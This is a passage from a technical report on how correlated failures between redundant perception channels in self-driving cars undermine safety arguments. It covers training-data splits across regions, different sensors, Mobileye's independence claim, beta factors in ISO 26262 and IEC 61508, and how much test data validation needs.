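Changing the fleet does not remove the problem in the last row, because a pedestrian behind a van is hidden from every car in the same position. The other rows describe decisions a developer can change if the supplier discloses them. If the supplier refuses, the developer cannot rule out a common origin and can rely only on the joint test.

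### The loss of accuracy in another region

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, measured how much worse car detectors perform when they are trained in a different place from where they are tested. They trained detectors on each of five driving datasets, including KITTI, from the area around Karlsruhe, and Waymo, from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. The detectors drew three-dimensional boxes around cars using data from *lidar*, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A detection counted as correct only if the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes was more than 70% of the total volume the two covered.

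The table gives average precision, out of 100, for unobstructed cars within 30 metres.

| Treatment of the detector | Trained on KITTI, tested on Waymo | Trained on Waymo, tested on KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Retrained after resizing the cars in its own data to the other region's average | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| Fine-tuned on 10 labelled scenes from the other region | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| True size substituted for the predicted size of each detected car | 77.1 | 78.2 |
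| Trained on the test region from the start | 85.3 | 82.5 |

Most of the loss in accuracy came from predicting boxes of the wrong size. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup truck about five metres long, and in Germany it was a four-metre Volkswagen Golf. Lidar reaches only the near sides of a car, so a detector has to infer the rest from the cars in its training data. When Wang and colleagues tested on KITTI and accepted overlaps below 40% between predicted and true boxes, detectors trained on other datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI, because they had found the cars but misjudged their dimensions.

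How much performance a channel loses outside the region it was trained in therefore depends on what counts as a failure. It may lose little when used abroad if it only has to detect that a car is ahead, but it may lose most of its value if it has to locate where a truck ends so that the planner can pull in behind it. Wang and colleagues reported only on cars, so their results don't show how many pedestrians a detector trained in another country would miss.

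The five fleets also differed in their lidar units, not only in region. The detector trained on nuScenes scored 89.0 on Lyft's Californian data and 73.4 on nuScenes itself for locating cars in a bird's-eye view. Wang and colleagues suggest that sensor quality matters more in testing than in training.

Camera-based detectors also lose accuracy when the cameras differ between fleets. According to *Test-time Correction* (2024), cars of similar shape at similar distances appear at different sizes in nuScenes and Waymo images because the cameras have different focal lengths and mountings. A detector that learned to judge distance with one camera therefore misjudges it with the other.

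*OV3D-Bench* (2026), a more recent comparison, shows that the loss can be larger in one direction than in the other. It tests detectors that estimate three-dimensional boxes from single camera images. Scores for this task are low even when the test data come from the same source as the training data.

| Test data | Score after training on KITTI | Score after training on nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 12.87 | 9.69 |
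| nuScenes | 2.78 | 7.95 |
| Argoverse 2 | 1.37 | 14.99 |

When tested on KITTI, the detector trained on nuScenes reached 75% of the score of the one trained on KITTI. When tested on nuScenes, the detector trained on KITTI reached 35% of the score of the one trained on nuScenes. KITTI contains only daytime scenes in clear weather, while nuScenes also includes night and rain. A developer who trains one channel on narrow data and the other on broad data may end up with a weak channel and a strong one.

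### The missing measurement between fleets

No published study appears to have measured ρ between detectors trained on different fleets' data. The cross-region studies test one detector at a time, so they show how p changes but not the covariance. Nagao and Machida measured joint failures between detectors, but they varied the architecture and camera position, not the training source. In *OV3D-Bench*, the share of objects detected varied far more between test datasets than between detectors, which only hints that many of the same scenes are hard for different detectors.

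The 2020 guidance *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* recommends diverse training sets, warns developers not to assume that failures are independent, and advises them to base estimates of failure correlation on experimental data where possible.

Public datasets from two fleets, A and B, would be enough for a first experiment. A team could train two detectors of the same design on separate halves of fleet A's data and two more on separate halves of fleet B's, with equal numbers of images and no shared pretrained weights. It would then run all four on a common test set drawn from new places in both regions and count the pedestrians that both detectors in each pair miss. The A–A and B–B pairs would show the effect of splitting data from one source, and comparing them with the four A–B pairs would show the effect of adding a second source. If the fleets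 use different cameras, the team should also retrain after converting both sets of images to the same resolution and field of view. Otherwise it could mistake an effect of the cameras for an effect of the region.

### When lower covariance is not worth its price

Suppose a car will drive half the time in a northern region and half in a southern one, and the developer has data from both. In heavy rain at night, which makes up 2% of images, every channel misses 30% of pedestrians. If the developer pools the data and splits it at random, each channel misses 1% of pedestrians in ordinary images from either region. If each channel trains on only one region, it misses 1% of pedestrians in ordinary images from that region and 5% in those from the other.

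| | Pooled data, random split | One region per channel |
|---|---|---|
| Each channel fails | 1.58% | 3.54% |
| Covariance of the difficulties | 0.0016 | 0.0010 |
| ρ | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Both fail | 0.19% | 0.23% |

Training the two channels on data from separate regions reduces the covariance between their failures by more than a third and brings ρ close to zero, but the car misses about a fifth more pedestrians. In ordinary scenes, both channels fail with probability 0.01 × 0.05, five times the 0.01² for the pair trained on pooled data.

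Now suppose that images of people on mobility scooters replace 1% of the ordinary images, and that the northern labellers mistakenly did not count these people as pedestrians. With pooled data, both channels learn from a mixture of right and wrong labels, and each misses half of the people on scooters. With one region per channel, A misses 95% of them and B misses 5%. A third arrangement, a shared core with separate additions, divides the ordinary images from both regions at random between the channels but gives each region's scooter images only to that region's channel.

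| Kind of image | Share | Pooled data (A, B) | One region per channel (A, B) | Shared core, separate additions (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, northern | 48.5% | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.05 | 0.01, 0.01 |
| Ordinary, southern | 48.5% | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01 |
| Heavy rain at night | 2% | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 |
| Person on a scooter | 1% | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 |
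| Both fail, all images | | 0.44% | 0.28% | 0.24% |

The order has reversed because pooling spread the labelling fault to both channels, which now does more harm than the loss of accuracy abroad. The shared core does best, but only because the developer knew in advance which images to keep apart. If the fault had been in the ordinary images, the shared core would have spread it to both channels.

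### Choosing between the arrangements

Training each channel on data from a different region protects against undiscovered faults, because anything specific to one region's data affects only one channel. This suits a car that will drive in both regions and whose detectors transfer well between them. The case for it is weaker if the car will drive in only one region, because one channel will always operate outside the region it was trained on.

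A shared core of training data suits conditions that every channel must handle, such as ordinary traffic and common weather. The separate additions should contain the data the developer trusts least, for example images that a new contractor labelled.

The remaining option is to train each channel on its own source, then adapt the one trained elsewhere to the region where the car will drive. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' results show how adaptation can affect a pair. They tested CLIP-S and BiT before and after training them on ImageNet, the dataset used to train their partner, ResNet-50. BiT was first trained on JFT, Google's large image collection.

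| Network paired with ResNet-50 | Its error rate | ρ (calculated) | Both wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-S, not adapted | 36.8% | 0.40 | 16.8% |
| CLIP-S, adapted | 24.3% | 0.54 | 15.5% |
| BiT, not adapted | 34.4% | 0.35 | 15.2% |
| BiT, adapted | 17.2% | 0.52 | 12.4% |

Adaptation raised the correlation in both cases but reduced coincident failures, because the networks became much more accurate. A team that chose its second channel only by the lowest ρ would therefore have picked the worse, unadapted version both times. Part of BiT's improvement may come from the labels, since before adaptation the researchers had to translate JFT's classes into ImageNet's.

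For driving, Wang and colleagues' ten labelled scenes recovered most of the lost accuracy. The developer can also check every label in a set that small by hand before the foreign channel trains on it. Adapting with thousands of scenes from the home fleet would also bring that fleet's labelling rules and recording habits into the foreign channel. The developer can add scenes in stages and measure the coincident failure rate after each stage, using one set of test images to decide when to stop and another for the final estimate.

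## Giving the channels different sensors

Two channels that receive the same picture lose the same information when the picture is bad. If low sun washes out a pedestrian, neither network can find that person, whichever fleet's images it learned from. A developer can avoid this by giving each channel a different kind of sensor, such as a camera for one and lidar or radar for the other. (Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves.)

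As with separate data sources, the rate of coincident failures depends on the covariance of the two channels' difficulties. The channels no longer receive the same input, so difficulty is now defined for a road scene instead of an image. Low sun makes a scene much harder for the camera but hardly any harder for radar, so it adds little to the covariance. A pedestrian behind a van is hard for both, which raises the covariance. The benefit of a second sensor therefore depends on how many failures have causes that affect mainly one sensor and how many have causes that affect both.

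### The diesel engine study

Sharkey and Sharkey's diesel engine study compares new starting weights, separate training data and different sensors on one task. The networks classified whether a ship's engine was injecting its fuel too early, too late or at the right moment. A simulator supplied the pressure and temperature inside the cylinder during each engine cycle. Either measurement was enough for the diagnosis, so some networks received the pressure, some the temperature, and some both.

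For each kind of input, the researchers trained networks on nine separate training sets, with nine sets of starting weights for each. They tested the resulting 243 networks on the same 314 new cycles. Average accuracy was 98.33% with pressure, 98.15% with temperature and 98.45% with both. Changing the sensor therefore barely affected accuracy, and every network had the same number of training examples. This is an advantage over the tests on separate halves of image datasets, where the networks with separate data were also less accurate.

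| Difference between the two networks | Range of ρ | Mean ρ (calculated) | Failures shared by an average pair, out of 314 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights (both use pressure) | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.96 | 5.0 |
| Training set (both use pressure) | 0.17 to 0.90 | 0.54 | 2.9 |
| Sensor (pressure or temperature) | −0.03 to 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.3 |

Separate training sets removed about two of the five shared failures, and different sensors removed nearly all of them. The values in the last row are approximate, because each published correlation between sensors combines networks with nine different starting weights. (For separate training sets, the study's text gives a maximum of 0.871, but its table contains a 0.902.)

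Sharkey and Sharkey report that 75% of the correlations between networks with different inputs were within 0.05 of zero. That figure includes networks that received both pressure and temperature, which share an input with every network they are compared to. The correlations for some of those pairs reached 0.77. Between networks that received only pressure and networks that received only temperature, 68 of the 81 correlations (84%) were within 0.05 of zero.

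Their explanation is that the link between input and diagnosis differs between the sensors, so the networks have to learn different functions. A cycle whose pressure curve lies on the border between normal and late injection may have a temperature curve that is easy to classify. They recommend different sensors as the first choice wherever good training data exist for more than one sensor.

### How far the engine results can be trusted

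Each network failed on only about five of the 314 test cycles. If two networks each fail on five, ρ is −0.02 when they share no failures and 0.19 when they share one. Most of the low correlations therefore mean only that the pair shared no failures on a small test set. The data were also simulated. The simulator had closely matched a real engine, but real pressure and temperature sensors can drift, get dirty or lose power together.

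The researchers used the correlations to pick three networks with different inputs, no two of which failed on the same cycle in the 314-cycle test set. A majority vote of the three was therefore certain to be right on all 314 cycles. It was also right on all 100 cycles of a second test set, but this is weak confirmation, since a single network with an accuracy of 98.33% would make no mistakes on 100 cycles about one time in five.

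Another trio in the same study used only pressure readings. One network received them unchanged, while the other two received them after a further small network had transformed them. Their accuracies were 99.3%, 98.1% and 95.7%, and no two failed on the same cycle in either test set. Shared failures can therefore disappear from a test of this size without a second sensor. However, Sharkey and Sharkey had tried several transformations and kept two that gave this result, so it is not evidence that transformations usually work.

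### The failures that pressure and temperature still shared

The 13 correlations above 0.05 between pressure and temperature networks follow a pattern that Sharkey and Sharkey do not discuss. Each sensor's training sets are numbered 1 to 9. In nine of the 13 cases, both networks had learned from sets 2, 3 or 7. In the other four, both had learned from sets 6 or 8.

Such a match would be unlikely if the set numbers were unrelated. The most plausible explanation is that pressure set 3 and temperature set 3 describe the same engine cycles, and that sets 2, 3 and 7 all lack examples of some condition. A network trained on any of them would then fail on that condition, whichever sensor it used. Failures of the pressure networks trained on these three sets were also highly correlated with one another (0.71 to 0.90). The study does not state whether the sets correspond, so this is an inference.

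A second sensor may not make up for a gap in the recorded conditions. A car fleet usually records camera and lidar data on the same drives. If none of those drives included an overturned lorry, neither network will have been trained on one. Training the camera channel on some drives and the lidar channel on others would mean that many rare conditions were missing from only one channel's data, but each network would have less data.

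### Five views of a handwritten digit

Gottschalk and colleagues tried to imitate different sensors with 3D-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits turned into three-dimensional clouds of points. It has 10,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. They rotated every digit to five viewing angles, flattened each view into a picture, and trained five networks to recognise digits, each from a different angle.

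The mean correlation between the networks' failures was 0.24, compared with about 0.6 for networks trained on separate halves of one image dataset. Individual networks classified 70% to 82% of the digits correctly. The next table compares the group with five independent networks of average accuracy.

| Networks that are right | Observed | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five | 97% | over 99% |
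| At least two | 92% | 98% |
| At least three | 82% | 90% |
| At least four | 65% | 63% |
| All five | 39% | 24% |

All five networks failed together on about 3% of the digits. Independent networks with the same accuracies would fail together on about 0.09%, so even this fairly low correlation made coincident failures more than 30 times as common.

The benefit of the extra views depended on how the system combined the networks' outputs. At least three of the five networks were right on 82% of the digits, no better than the best network alone. Adding up the probabilities that the networks gave to each possible digit, and choosing the highest total, raised accuracy to 89%. Penalising the networks for shared mistakes during training, which had helped slightly when they all received the same picture, brought no further improvement.

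Gottschalk and colleagues say these findings do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar. Tests with different views could understate the benefit of different sensors. All five pictures come from the same cloud of points, so a badly written 4 that looks like a 9 is a poor example in every view. No view has a problem of its own comparable to glare in a camera.

The experiment could also overstate the benefit. Looking at an object from another side reveals parts that the first view hides, but a camera and a lidar unit on the same car view the road from nearly the same place. The experiment doesn't show which of these two opposite errors is larger. The networks also failed far more often than a usable pedestrian detector would.

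### Mobileye's argument for separate subsystems

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance systems and automated vehicles, bases its safety argument on different sensors. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets out the original version. The target is a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a perception mistake that leads to an accident. Testing a complete system against that target would take more than a billion hours of driving, about what 3.3 million cars drive in a year.

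The paper proposes three subsystems based on different technologies, which vote on whether a situation is dangerous. It counts a *miss* when a subsystem takes a dangerous situation for a safe one, and a *ghost* when it takes a safe situation for a dangerous one, which can make the car brake hard in front of another. Full independence is not required. For any two subsystems and either kind of mistake, the paper assumes only that

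P(both make the mistake) ≤ c p_A p_B

for some constant c. The majority misses a danger only if at least two subsystems do. There are three pairs, so if each subsystem misses with a probability of at most p, the vote misses with a probability of at most 3cp². The same bound holds for ghosts, and adding the two gives 6cp². If c is near 1, a p of about 10⁻⁵ is enough, and the paper concludes that about 10⁵ test examples can replace 10⁹.

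The constant c has to be at least as large as the ratio to independence used earlier to compare networks, which is 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p. With p = 10⁻⁵, even tiny correlations make it large:

| ρ between each pair | Smallest possible c | Bound on dangerous mistakes per hour, 6cp² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.0001 | 11 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.01 | about 1,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.24 | about 24,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

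Even a correlation of 0.0001 puts the bound above the target. At 0.24, the value for the five views of a digit, the bound is barely lower than the 2 × 10⁻⁵ that a single subsystem would achieve for misses and ghosts together. The digit networks are far too inaccurate to predict the correlation between a car's subsystems, but they do show how heavily this argument depends on what "approximately independent" means.

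The paper supports the assumption by comparing what causes each sensor to fail, and gives no counts of joint failures. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, and cameras have the opposite strengths. Cameras and lidar both suffer in fog, heavy rain and snow, but the paper argues that they make different mistakes. A camera tends to miss objects, while lidar tends to report ghosts when its pulses bounce off particles in the air. These mistakes would not coincide, because misses and ghosts have separate bounds.

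This answer is only partly convincing. Fog also weakens the light that returns to the lidar, so the lidar and the camera can both miss a distant pedestrian in the same conditions. The paper's second defence is that a subsystem affected by fog will classify high speeds as dangerous and slow the car down, so that even an unnecessary emergency stop does little harm. This works only if the subsystem detects that its own view is poor.

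### Two channels and the product of their failure rates

Mobileye later divided its system into two subsystems. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, one uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, and the company has built development cars that can drive on either alone. Each subsystem has to detect everything that matters on the road and build its own complete model of the surroundings. Many other designs combine the sensors into a single model, for example by taking an object's type from the camera and its distance from the lidar. A failure of either sensor then damages the only model the car relies on.

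Mobileye expects this separation to reduce the driving data needed for validation from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands. Its December 2020 article, *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy*, says engineers can also check an update to one subsystem on the smaller dataset. On its page about safety methodology, Mobileye justifies the saving by treating the probability that both subsystems miss a critical object as the product of their individual probabilities of missing it. Using different sensors makes independence more plausible, but this calculation is accurate only if the misses are almost exactly independent.

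Journalists questioned the argument early on. Yoshida (2018), in *Can Mobileye Validate 'True Redundancy'?*, treated safety validation as the most important question about such cars. An article carried by MacSurfer examined the arithmetic. If each subsystem makes a sensing error less than once in 30,000 hours, Mobileye multiplies the two figures to get about one joint error in a billion hours. The article called independence the first of two big assumptions behind this step, and doubted that either was true.

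To see the effect of a shared condition, suppose it snows during 1% of driving hours, and each subsystem fails once in 300 hours of snow and never otherwise. Each then fails once in 30,000 hours overall, as required. Even if the failures are independent of each other while it snows, both occur in the same hour with probability 0.01 × (1/300)², or once in 9 million hours. The product rule gives once in 900 million hours. Testing the two subsystems separately could not reveal the difference.

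The product also changes with the unit of time. Each subsystem fails once in 1.8 million minutes, and multiplying gives one joint failure in 3.24 trillion minutes, or 54 billion hours. The calculation makes sense only if the unit matches the time during which two failures can combine to cause an accident. An hour is cautious for a detection error that lasts a second, but not for mud, which can stay on a lens for a whole trip.

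With two subsystems, there is also no majority when they disagree. If either can trigger the brakes, the combined false alarm rate is almost the sum of their separate rates, because different sensors produce different false detections. Even three subsystems do not always produce a majority. Mobileye points out that one may recommend turning left, another turning right and the third going straight.

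For such decisions, slides by Mobileye describe a scheme with three parts. A *primary* system proposes an answer, such as the position of the lane. A *guardian* judges whether the proposal is valid. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the answer of a third system, the *fallback*. The final answer is wrong only if at least two of the three parts fail:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its answer.
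- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its answer, and the fallback is wrong too.
- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects its answer and the fallback is wrong.

If each part fails with probability at most ε, the probability of a wrong answer is of the order of ε², but the slides give this estimate only for independent failures. A guardian that uses the same camera as the primary, or learned from the same labels, is likely to accept the mistakes it should reject.

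### What a second sensor removes and what it leaves

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) also argues for two separate sensing channels, so that one survives when the other fails, as when mud covers a camera lens or large metal plates confuse radar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which classifies the faults of cameras, lidar and radar, accepts that independence is a reasonable assumption for such isolated conditions. For example, direct sunlight can blind a camera while radar keeps measuring distances.

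It identifies other faults for which the assumption can fail. Software faults, such as frozen frames or delays, corrupt the data before the system combines it. *Synergistic* faults arise when an outside disturbance combines with wear inside a sensor or a shift in its position. Their symptoms can look like ordinary clutter, so the system may accept them as real objects, and a fault detector designed for single faults may miss them.

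The following table sorts the main causes for a camera channel that has a radar-lidar channel as its backup.

| Cause | Effect on the camera channel | Effect on the radar-lidar channel | Does the second sensor help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun or darkness | Loses contrast | Little, because it sends out its own signal | Yes |
| Mud on the camera lens | Loses part of the picture | None, unless mud covers its sensors too | Usually |
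| Metal plate on the road | Little | Radar may report an obstacle | Yes, if the car can tell which channel is right |
| Life-size poster of a person | May report a pedestrian | Lidar measures a flat surface | Yes, if the car can tell which channel is right |
| Fog, heavy rain or snow | Misses objects | Lidar degrades, radar much less | Only as far as radar can do the job alone |
| Pedestrian behind a van | Cannot see the person | Usually cannot detect the person either | Rarely |
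| Type of person or object missing from all the drives | May not recognise it | May not recognise it | Not reliably |
| Labelling rule that leaves out people on scooters | Learns to ignore them | Learns to ignore them | No |
| Frozen or delayed data on a shared computer | Works with an old scene | Works with an old scene | No |

In bad weather the second channel may have to rely on radar alone. People reflect radio waves much more weakly than cars do, so a radar that reliably detects vehicles in snow may still miss a pedestrian. The developer should test the channel in snow with the lidar switched off before depending on it.

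The rows for missing objects and labelling rules concern problems in the training data, which changing the sensor does not fix. Labelling can even create a new dependence between the channels. If people draw boxes around pedestrians in the camera images and a program transfers these boxes to the lidar data, both channels are trained to treat any pedestrian the labellers missed as background.

A lidar network may still cope better with an unfamiliar object, because it can detect that something solid is in the way without identifying it. This helps if the car brakes for any obstacle, but not if the channel has to identify an object before reporting it.

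### How the causes add up

Suppose a team tests a camera channel and a lidar channel on 10,000 pedestrians and finds the cause of every miss.

| Cause | Camera channel misses | Lidar channel misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness or glare | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Too few laser points at long range | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Hidden behind a vehicle | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Unlike anyone in the training data | 15 | 15 | 10 |
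| Total | 100 | 100 | 35 |

Most of each channel's misses involve only its own sensor, but ρ is 0.34 and both channels miss the same 35 people. If their failures were independent, they would have only one miss in common. A third kind of sensor on the same roof would detect few of these 35 people.

Separate training data could reduce the failures in the last row if the camera and lidar networks learned from different drives and each dataset contained some kinds of people that the other lacked. Neither separate data nor different sensors helps much with people behind vehicles. The car has to pass parked vans slowly enough to stop, or receive data from a sensor in another position, such as a camera on a lamp post.

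### Counting joint failures of real sensors

To build its own version of this table, a team needs recordings of the same scenes taken by both sensors at the same time. It should also decide in advance what counts as a failure. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* raises the question of whether a sensor that identifies an object in 59 of 60 frames has failed, and proposes counting only failures that affect the safety of the drive. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the team could count a miss when a channel has not reported the person by the last moment the car could still stop. This rule also lets the team compare sensors with different frame rates.

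The correct answers should come from a source other than the two sensors under test. If labellers work only from the camera images and lidar points, they never label a person who is invisible in both, and the test leaves out the joint failures it is meant to count. On a test track, the team can place dummies at known positions. On public roads, it can use a recording from a second vehicle or a roadside camera.

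Testing three pairs of channels on the same scenes would show what the second sensor contributes. The pairs could be two camera channels trained on separate drives, a camera and a lidar channel trained on the same drives, and a camera and a lidar channel trained on separate drives. Comparing the third pair with the first would isolate the effect of the sensor, and comparing it with the second would isolate the effect of separating the data when the sensors differ, for which the engine study could provide only suggestive evidence.

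The team should report the counts separately for clear days, darkness, rain, fog and snow, because an average over mostly clear days can hide a condition in which the pair is hardly better than one sensor.

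## Stating the independence claim and judging it

A developer presents the results of the split and the tests in a *safety case*, a written, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. An assessor then decides whether the evidence supports the argument. In this argument, "independent" can mean that two training sets share no images or that two channels' failures are statistically independent, and the first does not imply the second.

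### Five claims and the evidence for each

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The training sets have no item in common | A list of the files in each partition, with their hashes |
| A fault in one drive's data reaches only one channel | A split by drive, a near-duplicate search between the partitions, and a list of everything else the channels share |
| The split made coincident failures rarer | Counts for pairs trained with and without the split, on the same test set |
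| Both channels fail together on at most one input in N | A count of coincident failures for the deployed pair, on images that represent the conditions of use |
| The channels fail independently | Evidence that ρ is no larger than about p |

The fourth claim holds regardless of what causes the failures, so a developer who can prove it does not need the fifth. The fifth is attractive because it would save a great deal of test data.

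### Dependent failures and training data in the car standards

ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, is the main standard for electronic safety in road vehicles. Its *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) sets requirements for the *analysis of dependent failures* and includes an annex with a framework for identifying such failures. According to exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*, which explains the 2011 edition, the analysis checks whether a single event or cause can defeat elements that should be independent. The result matters for *decomposition*, in which a developer divides one strict safety requirement between redundant elements so that each can meet a less strict one.

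Independence in this sense rules out both common causes and *cascading failures*, in which one element's failure causes another to fail, according to Embitel's supplier guide *How important is dependent failure analysis in ISO 26262*. If detector A crashes the computer that also runs detector B, both fail, even if the developer trained them on separate images.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and Part 9 excludes the nominal performance of the electronics. But a detector can run exactly as built and still miss a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers risks from such *output insufficiencies*, where an AI system's output is not good enough for its task.

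ISO's draft of August 2024 has a separate clause on training data, covering the dataset lifecycle from safety analysis through requirements, design, verification and validation to maintenance. Measures for architectural redundancy appear in an annex. None of the draft's headings mentions dividing training data between redundant channels, so a developer who relies on such a split should explicitly connect the dataset work to the redundancy measures. For each fault identified in the dataset safety analysis, the developer can state in the safety case whether it would affect one channel or both.

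In October 2024, ISO registered a project to revise Part 9 of ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8800 was still in its first edition in June 2026.

### The beta factor

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, an older standard for industrial safety systems from the International Electrotechnical Commission. An annex to Part 6 of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) gives a method for estimating how much hardware-related common causes add to the probability of failure. The method uses the *beta factor*, β, the share of a component's failures that affect all the redundant channels at once. If each of two redundant sensors fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours and β is 5%, a common cause disables both once in 2 million hours.

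The developer estimates β from a checklist. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, count 37 questions on eight kinds of defence. One is whether the channels' signal cables run separately, and another is whether the sensors use different physical principles, such as pressure and temperature. Each favourable answer earns points, and the total determines β. According to Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, the resulting β ranges from 0.5% to 5% for the logic units that process signals, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves.

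Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six Norwegian oil and gas installations to compare such values with experience. They recommended values of 11% to 20%, depending on the type of equipment, whereas an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%.

Even with good records, β depends on how the analyst counts. Among 346 instruments that measure liquid levels, 54 had dangerous failures that automatic checks had not detected. Thirteen of these failures occurred in three common-cause events, which affected nine, two and two instruments.

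| Method | Estimate of β |
|---|---|
| Count every instrument that failed in a common cause event | 13/54, or 24% |
| Count each event as two failures | 6/47, or 13% |
| Count pairs of failures, assuming groups of nine instruments | 18% |

A team that tests detectors on video faces the same choice. If both channels miss one pedestrian for 30 frames, the team has to decide whether to count that as one coincident failure or 30.

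Hauge and colleagues also distinguish a failure's *root cause* from the *coupling factor* that lets the cause affect several components. If sand in a pipe makes two valves fail, the sand is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that the valves are similar and share the pipe. For two networks, the root cause might be a labelling rule that leaves out people on mobility scooters, and the coupling factor is the use of that rule in both data partitions.

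### The third edition of IEC 61508

The third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. A draft of Part 2 that IEC (2025) circulated for voting adds a mandatory annex on common cause failure analysis, including a list of possible initiating causes. Voting on the final text of that part closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026).

The draft of Part 6 from IEC (2025) adds ways to estimate β for circuit boards and complex semiconductors. The annex on β remains guidance, and the annex's title still limits the method to hardware-related failures. A developer can therefore use the method for the computers that run the two networks, but a good score for separate cables is no evidence about what the networks learned.

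### Comparing β with measured correlations

The beta factor and the error correlation measure nearly the same thing when failures are rare. If each of two channels fails with probability p, the beta-factor model gives

P(both fail) ≈ βp + (1 − β)²p²

The first term covers common causes and the second covers coincidences. For small p the first term dominates, just as ρp dominates in the formula for coincident failures, so β ≈ ρ. For example, with p = 0.0001 and β = 0.05, ρ is also about 0.05.

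| Redundant channels | β or ρ |
|---|---|
| Logic units, IEC checklist | 0.005 to 0.05 |
| Sensors and final elements, IEC checklist | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| Oil and gas equipment, field data | 0.11 to 0.20 |
| Image networks trained on separate halves of one dataset | 0.58 and 0.65 |
| ResNet-50 and ALIGN, with different data and training objectives | 0.37 |
| Networks that each see a digit from a different angle | 0.24 |
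| Engine networks that use pressure or temperature | 0.04 |

The image networks trained on separate halves have correlations about six times the highest value in the IEC checklist. Only the engine networks fall within its range, and that result comes from a simulator and 314 test cycles. (The image networks fail often, so the approximation is rougher for them, and their β would be somewhat higher than ρ.)

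None of these values predicts ρ for two detectors in a car, but they make it unreasonable to assume a hardware value without measuring ρ. If a safety case used a β of 0.05 and the true correlation were 0.58, coincident failures would be about 12 times as common as predicted.

### How much test data independence would save

Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that directly proving better-than-human driving would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames. They started from German traffic in 2019, when people drove at least 250 million kilometres for each death that a driver caused. The table follows their most favourable assumptions.

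| Step | Factor | Labelled frames needed |
|---|---|---|
| One frame every 10 metres for 250 million km | | 25 billion |
| 95% confidence from a test without any failure | 3 | 75 billion |
| The car has to be ten times safer than a human | 10 | 750 billion |
| Perception may cause only half of the remaining risk | 2 | 1.5 trillion |

The factor of 3 comes from the probability of passing the test by luck. A system that fails with probability p per kilometre completes N kilometres without a failure with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, or about e^(−pN). This drops to 5% when pN is 3, so a test without failures has to cover 3/p kilometres. Labelling the frames, at five minutes each and the German minimum wage, would cost about 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's annual economic output at the time.

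The target in this calculation is a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per kilometre. Two independent channels meet it if each has a failure probability of at most its square root, 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Each channel then needs a test of about 261,000 km. The factor rises from 3 to 3.7 because both tests have to succeed. At 100 frames per kilometre, separate test sets for the two channels total 52 million frames.

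The total depends on the unit, as with Mobileye's failure rates per hour. The unit here is one kilometre. If each frame counted as a trial instead, the same calculation would give about 5 million frames.

When failures are correlated, the pair fails with probability of about ρp + p². At ρ = 0.01 the second term is negligible, so each channel's allowed failure rate is only 100 times the whole system's. This cuts the data requirement by a factor of 100, to 15 billion frames, or 37 billion with separate test sets and the stricter confidence level. The next table applies the same method to other correlations. Only its first and third rows come from Gottschalk and colleagues.

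| ρ | Frames needed to test two channels separately |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52 million |
| 0.0001 | 380 million |
| 0.01 | 37 billion |
| 0.24 | 0.89 trillion |
| 0.58 | 2.1 trillion |

At 0.58, testing the channels separately takes more data than testing the pair directly, which takes 1.5 trillion frames. The developer would do better to run both channels on the same frames and count the frames on which both fail.

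### Proving that the correlation is low

The calculation so far takes ρ as known, but the developer has to prove that too. To show that B repeats at most 1% of A's failures, the developer needs about 300 failures of A, by the same rule of 3, with B right every time. Meeting the overall target at ρ = 0.01 requires that A fail at most once in 50 million kilometres. Collecting 300 failures would then take 15 billion kilometres, or 1.5 trillion frames, which is as much driving as testing the whole system directly.

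The result is the same for any other small ρ. The team needs 3/ρ failures of A, which takes 3/(ρp) kilometres, and ρp is roughly the failure probability of the pair. A lower ρ would allow a less reliable A, which would fail more often, but the team would need to observe more failures.

For full independence, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate a similar sample size from the confidence interval of a correlation coefficient. If the true correlation is zero, the number of samples needed to show that it is no larger than p is about 2.7 divided by the target probability, compared with 3 divided by that probability for the direct test.

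A team can collect failures faster by testing only in difficult conditions, such as heavy rain at night. The resulting value of ρ applies to those conditions, but it would still be useful evidence, particularly if the team also knows how often the car will drive in them.

### The reply that a moderate gain is enough

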